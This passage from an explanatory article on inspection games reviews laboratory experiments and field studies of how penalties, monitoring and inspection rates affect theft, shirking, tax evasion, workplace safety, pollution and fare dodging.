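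Rauhut and Junker proposed two explanations and simulated both. In their model of bounded learning, people misjudge how likely the other side is to steal or inspect, but respond correctly to that estimate. If the estimate were pure guesswork, citizens would steal at a rate of *g*/*p*, which is 83% or 20% here, and half of the inspectors would inspect whatever the penalty. No mixture of guesswork and experience reproduced the data. In their model of bounded decision-making, the choice itself is noisy, and the model fitted well when about half of each decision was random. They concluded that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. Quantal response also fits the data fairly well, so the data support noisy choices in general more firmly than this particular kind of noise.

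People may also be slow to learn. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted a model called fictitious play, in which players expect opponents to act as they have on average so far, and found that participants updated their expectations slowly. After the harsher penalty reduced theft, theft gradually rose again, and it rose most among the citizens who had been deterred most at first. On this account, deterrence is partly temporary, lasting until people notice that inspectors are checking less. But in slides from a 2006 talk, Rauhut reported a rising trend in theft only for the sessions that began with the light penalty, not for those that began with the harsh one, so the evidence for a steady return to equilibrium is weak.

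### Fines, bonuses and long relationships

In theory, fining violators reduces violations, but paying compliers a bonus increases violations, because the inspector pays the bonus and so inspects less. Nosenzo and colleagues tested both in a 2014 experiment in which each pair played only once and an inspection automatically triggered the fine or bonus. Fines reduced shirking and inspections and raised combined earnings. Bonuses neither reduced shirking nor raised combined earnings.

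In *A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance*, Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues replaced the inspector with a computer that audited three people at random in each group of nine, however many were honest. Each of the 162 students could keep £10 or pay it as tax. In one version, the fines went to the people whom the audit had found honest. This raised compliance compared with sharing the fines among everyone except the evaders, but only when each tax payment also brought £2 to every member of the group. A token reward of 5 pence had no effect, so the larger rewards did not work just by hinting at what the experimenters wanted. Part of the effect came from a belief that others would pay. The result fits the theory's explanation that bonuses fail because the inspector responds by inspecting less, which could not happen here because the audit rate was fixed. However, the theory also predicts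 that a selfish player would never pay the tax.

Employers and workers usually meet more than once. In the experiment whose payoffs opened the first section, Nosenzo and colleagues kept the same employer and worker together for at least 70 rounds. In the equilibrium of a single round, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the worker shirks 75% of the time. In the basic game, employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but workers shirked only 46% of the time. Inspections rose to 75% in the last third of the experiment, while shirking stayed far below that throughout, so slow learning can't explain the gap.

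Noisy choices don't explain this behavior either. When 46% of workers shirk, an inspection saves the employer 9.2 points on average and costs 15, yet employers inspected 70% of the time. A pair that behaved like the average pair can't be in a quantal response equilibrium, which requires players to choose the better action more often than the worse one. Impulse balance doesn't fit well either, since it predicts 60% shirking and 50% inspection.

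The employers look more like the patient inspector described earlier, who keeps checking at about the rate that makes the worker indifferent and so holds shirking below the level at which a single inspection is worthwhile. Workers earned 21 points on average when they shirked and 20 when they worked, and employers earned 22.8 points a round instead of the predicted 15. Employers may also have inspected out of resentment, because a shirker who isn't inspected earns 35 points while the employer earns 5, and an inspection narrows the gap to 15 and 10. The experiment doesn't separate the two motives.

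In other versions, employers could punish or reward the worker after seeing the round's earnings, which revealed whether the worker had shirked. They could spend up to 5 points, and each point spent took 3 points from the worker or gave the worker 3. Some versions allowed this only after an inspection, and others allowed it whether or not the employer had inspected. A selfish employer playing a single round would never spend the points, so in theory these options should not change behavior unless the players look ahead to later rounds.

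| Employer's extra options | Inspection | Shirking | Employer's earnings | Worker's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Punish, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Reward, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Either, only after inspecting | 66% | 31% | 25.0 | 22.1 |
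| Either at any time | 20% | 11% | 35.5 | 29.2 |

Every option reduced shirking. When employers had to inspect first, punishments and rewards reduced it equally, but employers kept the gains from punishment and shared those from rewards with workers. When they could reward at any time, they mostly stopped inspecting. An employer who paid the full reward without inspecting spent 5 points instead of 15, and left the worker with the same 35 points as a successful shirker. This arrangement can be an equilibrium if both expect at least a one in six chance of meeting again. From round 70 on, the chance of another round was four in five.

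The threat of punishment seems to have deterred shirking more than punishment itself did. When employers could punish only after inspecting, 48% of shirkers who received the maximum punishment shirked again in the next round, compared with 50% of those who received none. Rewards seemed to have a larger effect. When employers could reward at any time, only 2% of workers who received the full reward without an inspection shirked in the next round, against 32% of those who worked and received nothing. Some of this difference reflects pairs who were already cooperating. Nosenzo and colleagues compared each worker only with their own behavior in other rounds and estimated that the full reward reduced shirking by about 15 percentage points.

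The two sets of experiments gave different results on bonuses because the payments served different purposes. In the single-round game, the employer paid a bonus only after an inspection and had no later round in which to benefit from goodwill. In the long relationship, employers could reward without inspecting and could stop rewarding a worker who shirked. When employers could both reward and punish, most rewarded more often than they punished.

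### Hidden costs of control

All the models so far assume that an inspection affects the inspectee only through the risk of a penalty. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld questioned this in a 2006 experiment on what they called the hidden costs of control. Workers had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each point given up. Before the worker chose, the employer could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum, so the employer should always earn more by imposing one.

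With a minimum of 10 points, workers gave about 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when employers set no minimum. A minimum of 5 reduced giving even more. With a minimum of 20, workers gave about as much as with none, because the increase from selfish workers roughly offset the decrease from generous ones. Many workers apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave no more than they had to.

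Control in this experiment was free and certain to work, unlike in an inspection game. But the result suggests that inspections too rare to deter selfish people may do nothing except discourage people who would have complied anyway.

In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) found a similar pattern when participants could steal from one another and the experimenters set the probability and size of the punishment. Participants stole more as deterrence became stronger, except when it was very strong. Selfish participants responded as Becker would predict, but fair-minded ones did not.

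David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) had workers do a real task on a computer and let employers choose how closely to monitor them. Closer monitoring generally increased effort, but beyond a certain point it reduced effort, mainly when the employer and worker had a personal connection and the worker's output affected the employer's income. Falk and Kosfeld, by contrast, found that weak control reduced effort, so the two experiments don't give a simple rule for how much monitoring is too much.

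The long-running pairs showed no sign of such resentment. In versions where employers could punish or reward only after inspecting, workers who were inspected while working were about 20 percentage points less likely to shirk in the next round than those who worked without being inspected. In versions that gave employers more discretion, the difference was not statistically significant. These workers knew from the start that inspections were part of the job, whereas Falk and Kosfeld's employers chose whether to control workers at all.

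### What students and small stakes can show

Nearly all participants in these experiments were university students, and they played for small amounts. In the Leipzig experiment, a theft earned a citizen 50 cents, the harsh penalty cost €2.50, and an inspection cost the inspector 10 cents. Each point was worth five times as much to a citizen as to an inspector, and an inspector lost almost nothing by deciding carelessly.

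The alternatives to Nash equilibrium differ on how much the size of the stakes matters. In a quantal response equilibrium, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying *λ* by ten. With *λ* at 2 instead of 0.2, the harsh penalty would cut theft only from 57% to 43%, and inspections would fall from 81% to 21%, much as Tsebelis predicted. In an impulse balance equilibrium, multiplying every payoff by ten would change nothing. If quantal response is the better account, these experiments overstate how much penalties deter crime among people with more at stake.

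Horne and Rauhut argue that experiments with students are good for testing whether a mechanism exists, but not for measuring how important it is elsewhere. The experimenters assign the penalty, so it can't be a response to crime, as it may be in real crime statistics. Students may steal more or less than other people, but in this view a change in the penalty should move both groups in the same direction, unless the trait that sets students apart also changes how people respond. Fairness may be such a trait, since Hörisch and Strassmair found that fair-minded and selfish participants reacted differently to the same deterrent. A group with fewer fair-minded people could therefore respond differently to a weak penalty.

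Laboratories cannot impose prison sentences or criminal records, and the inspectors in these games, unlike most police officers, earned a reward for each catch. Experimenters have also tested the prediction that costlier inspections lead to more violations much less than the prediction about penalties. When Nosenzo and colleagues reviewed the literature, they knew of only one earlier experiment that varied the cost of an inspection, published in 2005 by Paul Glimcher and colleagues.

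## What happens when real inspection policies change?

Records from real inspectors cover people with more at stake than the few euros in a laboratory experiment. But these records are much harder to interpret than laboratory data, because inspectors go where they expect violations and people behave better when they expect an inspection.

Suppose a safety agency inspects 50 of 100 workplaces. Without inspection, half of the 100 are dangerous and would have 10 injuries a year each, and half are safe and would have 2. The agency spends 40 of its 50 inspections on dangerous workplaces, and each inspection prevents a tenth of the injuries at that workplace. The inspected workplaces then average 7.6 injuries a year and the others 3.6. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that inspections double the number of injuries.

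David Levine, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained to a US congressional subcommittee why decades of such comparisons had settled so little. Levine (2012) argues in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that following the same workplaces over time doesn't solve the problem. Injury rates usually fall back after a spike, so if a bad accident brings in an inspector, the inspection gets credit for an improvement that would have come anyway. Inspections can also make injury rates look worse, because inspectors often demand more complete injury logs. After the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

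To measure the effect of inspections, researchers need them to vary for reasons unrelated to violations, as in a lottery. But in a lottery, the inspector no longer decides whether to inspect. In Tsebelis's terms, the inspectee then faces a risk, like rain, rather than an opponent. Randomized inspections are therefore a good test of whether people violate less when the risk of detection rises. They provide little evidence on whether inspectors cut back when violations fall, or whether violations increase when inspections become more expensive.

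### Invented pledges at a call center

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyzes an experiment that an American telephone fundraising company ran on its own staff in 1994. Callers at its 16 sites earned bonuses for the pledges they reported, so they could earn more by inventing some. To catch false reports, the company called back a sample of donors and deducted any pledge that the donor denied. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible.

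At four sites, the company secretly called back 25% of donors but reported only some of the results, so that callers saw what looked like a rate of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. It assigned these rates to the sites at random and changed the rate at three sites after eight weeks. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore count false pledges equally well at every site while varying the risk that callers perceived.

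Suspicious pledges, such as those the donor denied making, averaged about 2% of the pledges that donors confirmed. At the four sites, this ratio was about 3 percentage points higher after a week in which callers saw no call-back results than under a visible rate of 25%. At visible rates between 2% and 15%, it was less than 1 point higher than at 25%.

The basic inspection game also predicts a jump in violations, but when the inspection rate falls below *g*/*p*. A caller caught inventing a pledge normally lost only the pay for that pledge, so the penalty *p* was about equal to the gain *g*. Only a call-back for every pledge would then have removed the temptation, unless the caller feared dismissal, which was possible after an unusual number of suspicious pledges. Yet a visible rate of 2% seems to have worked almost as well as 10%. Nagin and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate small risks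 but recognize a risk of zero. Callers could also have noticed the zero rate quickly by talking to one another. At a 10% rate, a caller who invented four pledges a week would have had about a one in four chance of a week without a deduction, and the chance that three such callers all had one would have been less than 2%.

Some comparisons between the sites are weak because the sites differed in other ways. At the site with a visible rate of zero, 39 surveyed callers had 81 suspicious pledges in the week before they could have noticed the change, far more per person than at the other sites, and 124 in the week after. The number also rose at the site that stayed at 10%, from 17 to 28. Comparing the same callers over all 14 weeks gives better evidence. Using only the differences that came from the assigned rates, Nagin and colleagues estimated that each suspicious pledge a caller got away with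 led to about 0.7 more the following week.

Many callers did not respond, and the typical caller made almost no suspicious pledges in any week. Like the habitually honest taxpayers in the model by Graetz and colleagues, these callers do not fit a game in which everybody compares *g* with *yp*. Callers who thought well of the company responded about half as strongly to getting away with a false pledge as callers who thought poorly of it.

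One result contradicts the theory. Callers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job had more to lose from dismissal, so a lapse in monitoring should have tempted them less, but they responded to it more strongly than the others did. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of them expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor self-control.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes another field experiment, in which students had a job identifying euro coins. It measured how monitoring affected conduct that the employer did not check, as well as the quality of the work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, as the theory would predict if a mild penalty leaves *yp* below *g*. It also made students less punctual, whatever the penalty. It did not affect theft, and about 10% of the students stole.

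### Danish taxpayers and the threat of an audit

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income, and neither affected how much they declared of the income others had reported.

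This supports the claim that the risk of detection deters evasion. A letter can hardly raise that risk where a computer can compare the return with somebody else's report, because detection is already nearly certain, but it raises the risk a great deal where there is nothing to compare. The result also supports Louis Wilde's advice to extend third-party reporting. Most Danish income is reported this way, which helps to explain why overall evasion was modest.

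The letters also test commitment, because the authority announced an audit risk in advance and taxpayers responded as if they believed it. Graetz and colleagues had doubted that taxpayers would believe a published audit policy, but a personal letter is more specific. The experiment can't show how a tax agency would respond to returns, since a lottery decided whom to audit in the first year. It probably also underestimates evasion, because auditors can't trace all unrecorded income.

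### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others, each matched to an inspected firm by industry and region and as closely as possible by size. They counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers, to avoid the problem with injury logs.

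Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The improvement lasted at least the five years the researchers could follow. They found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

Despite the study's title, the US Department of Labor's review treats it as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspection agency drew its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. These may have included firms that the agency selected but never inspected. Injuries had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison firms before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between the two groups less likely.

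In the basic game, people comply because they might be inspected, and a past inspection gives them no reason to behave better unless it changes the risk of another. The California study instead measured the effect on firms that inspectors had already visited, and Levine acknowledged that its method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects other firms. A lasting improvement is easy to explain if inspectors get firms to fix hazards that stay fixed, as with the restaurants' refrigerators. Firms may also learn that a second visit would cost them more.

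A third possibility is that firms didn't know what their hazards were costing them. Workers' compensation averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% drop saves about $6,600. Levine added indirect costs, such as lost production, which executives in an insurer's survey estimated at two to five times the direct costs. That brings the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection over five years. If that is roughly right and the repairs cost less, those firms had been losing money by neglecting safety. In the inspection game, by contrast, a violator always gains from an undetected violation, and the inspector has no useful information to offer.

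The same researchers later studied a federal program in which OSHA allocated some inspections at random. According to a summary published by the foundation Arnold Ventures, the program covered the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, many with two to four times the average US injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction.

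They also estimated that an agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article based on this research, notes that the choice of sites matters a great deal because agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of those they oversee.

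These calculations cover only what happens at inspected workplaces. If employers learned how the agency chose, some would realize they were unlikely to be inspected, and the loss of deterrence might offset part of the gain. Employers near the top of the list would have a reason to reduce injuries, or to record fewer of them.

### Why doubling inspections did little in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and far more polluting plants than its inspectors can cover. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether more inspections would help. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of public policies, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 plants to extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Plants in the first group were due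 one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The experiment funded the extra visits and assigned them at random, so the regulator could not choose where to send them.

Duflo and colleagues found that the plants assigned extra visits were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the limits, but they complied only slightly more often.

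In the inspection game, deterrence depends on the inspection rate multiplied by the penalty, so smaller penalties may explain the result. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. Random visits were less likely to reach these plants, so the average inspection in the first group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. Twice as many inspections therefore brought much less than twice the expected penalty.

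The increase in inspections hardly mattered to an ordinary violator. Suppose cleaning its waste properly would cost a plant 100 points a year, and each citation costs it 10 points in trouble and paperwork. One visit a year then costs the plant 10 points and three visits cost it 30, so it saves money by polluting in both cases. Indian law also allowed regulators to close a plant or cut off its utilities, but a regulator will hesitate to do that to a plant slightly over the limit, so in Franckx's terms the fine for half measures was too low.

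The study also gives rare field evidence on how inspectors choose their targets. When the Gujarat regulator could decide which plants to inspect, it chose those where it was most likely to find a violation, as the inspector in the theory would. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

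This estimate comes from a model that assumes the regulator uses its information to reduce pollution as much as possible. Discretion would be worth less if officials used it to protect friends or collect bribes. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This agrees with the earlier result that more accurate inspections can be worth more than additional ones.

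### Catching fare dodgers or deterring them

Inspectors on Swiss public transport caught 1,173,295 passengers without a valid ticket in 2025, and the number has risen every year since 2019. We can't tell from these counts alone whether more passengers are dodging fares or inspectors are catching more of those who do.

Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, asked whether inspectors catch more people in uniform or in plain clothes. They had records of 178,686 inspections in 2025 by PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. Inspectors in plain clothes caught an average of 0.61 passengers an hour, and those in uniform 0.41.

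Uniforms were not assigned at random, and uniformed inspections were more common in larger towns and on lines where more residents held travelcards. The researchers therefore used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to compare inspections made in similar circumstances. They estimated that uniforms reduced catches by 0.156 an hour, or about 26% of the average. The estimate could still be wrong if, for example, experienced inspectors preferred plain clothes. The records don't show whether they did.

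Inspectors checked about as many passengers per hour in uniform as in plain clothes. Wallimann and colleagues therefore think the difference is mostly due to immediate deterrence, with passengers who notice the uniform buying a ticket or avoiding the inspector. These passengers are responding to the risk of detection, but the effect may last only while the inspector is on the bus. Three-quarters of Swiss tickets are sold digitally, and a passenger with a phone can wait until they see a uniform before paying.

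Each hour of inspection in uniform reduces the operator's income from fines by 14 to 16 francs. If the deterred passengers bought tickets at 5 francs each, the operator would recover less than one franc of this. Uniforms pay for themselves only if they also lead people to buy about three more tickets on later trips for each hour of inspection. Wallimann and colleagues think that uniforms may deter more on later trips, but their data cover only the inspections themselves. The theory gives some reason to doubt this effect, because passengers who know that some inspectors wear plain clothes still face a risk on a bus with no uniform in sight. Uniforms could help mainly by reminding passengers that inspectors exist.

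The researchers also had a computer choose between uniforms and plain clothes for each line and time, and it chose plain clothes in 91.8% of cases. It was set to maximize catches per hour, which is the aim of the contractor who keeps the fines, not of an operator that also sells the tickets. The exceptions included some lines that had been inspected heavily in the previous month. This fits the deterrence explanation, because passengers there presumably already expected an inspector, so a uniform changed little.

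Two earlier studies that Wallimann and colleagues cite had similar findings. In December 2016, ticket inspectors on the city buses in Münster, Germany, switched from uniforms to civilian clothes. They then caught more passengers without a valid ticket but fewer who had forgotten or not stamped one. Because the whole company switched at once, anything else that changed at the time could have contributed to these results. Research in Lyon found that visible checks can make fare dodging look rarer than it is, because dodgers avoid them.

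Using three years of Italian data, Benedetto Barabino and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the best share of passengers to inspect was 3.8%. A later analysis of about 57,000 inspections at stops in Cagliari put the most profitable rate between 3.4% and 4.0%. In Avenhaus's model, a rate of 3.8% would correspond to a fine of about 26 times the fare. The Italian estimates are not quite comparable with that model, though, because they are for the rate an operator should commit to when it takes the passengers' response into account.

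The difference matters if passengers vary. Suppose again that the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 and a check costs 1.50. Passengers also dislike traveling without a ticket, some not at all and others as much as if it cost them 10 euros, with every amount in between equally common. A passenger dodges the fare only if the expected saving exceeds this dislike, which gives:

| Passengers checked | Fare dodgers | Operator's net income per passenger | Share of inspection costs that fines cover |
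|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | €2.811 | 480% |
| 4% | 6% | €2.904 | 240% |
| 4.6% | 2.5% | €2.925 | 100% |
| 4.8% | 1.25% | €2.927 | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | €2.925 | 0% |

An operator that wants fines to cover the cost of its inspectors will stop increasing the inspection rate at 4.6%. The most profitable rate is slightly higher because each extra check also persuades some passengers to buy tickets, which brings in income beyond the fines. Profit hardly changes near that rate, so an operator loses little by missing it slightly.

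At the most profitable inspection rate, fines cover only half the cost of the inspections, and the shortfall in Munich is about that large. The figure of exactly half assumes that passengers' scruples are evenly spread, and Avenhaus's explanation of the shortfall may still be right. But an operator that loses money on ticket inspections does not necessarily employ too many inspectors.
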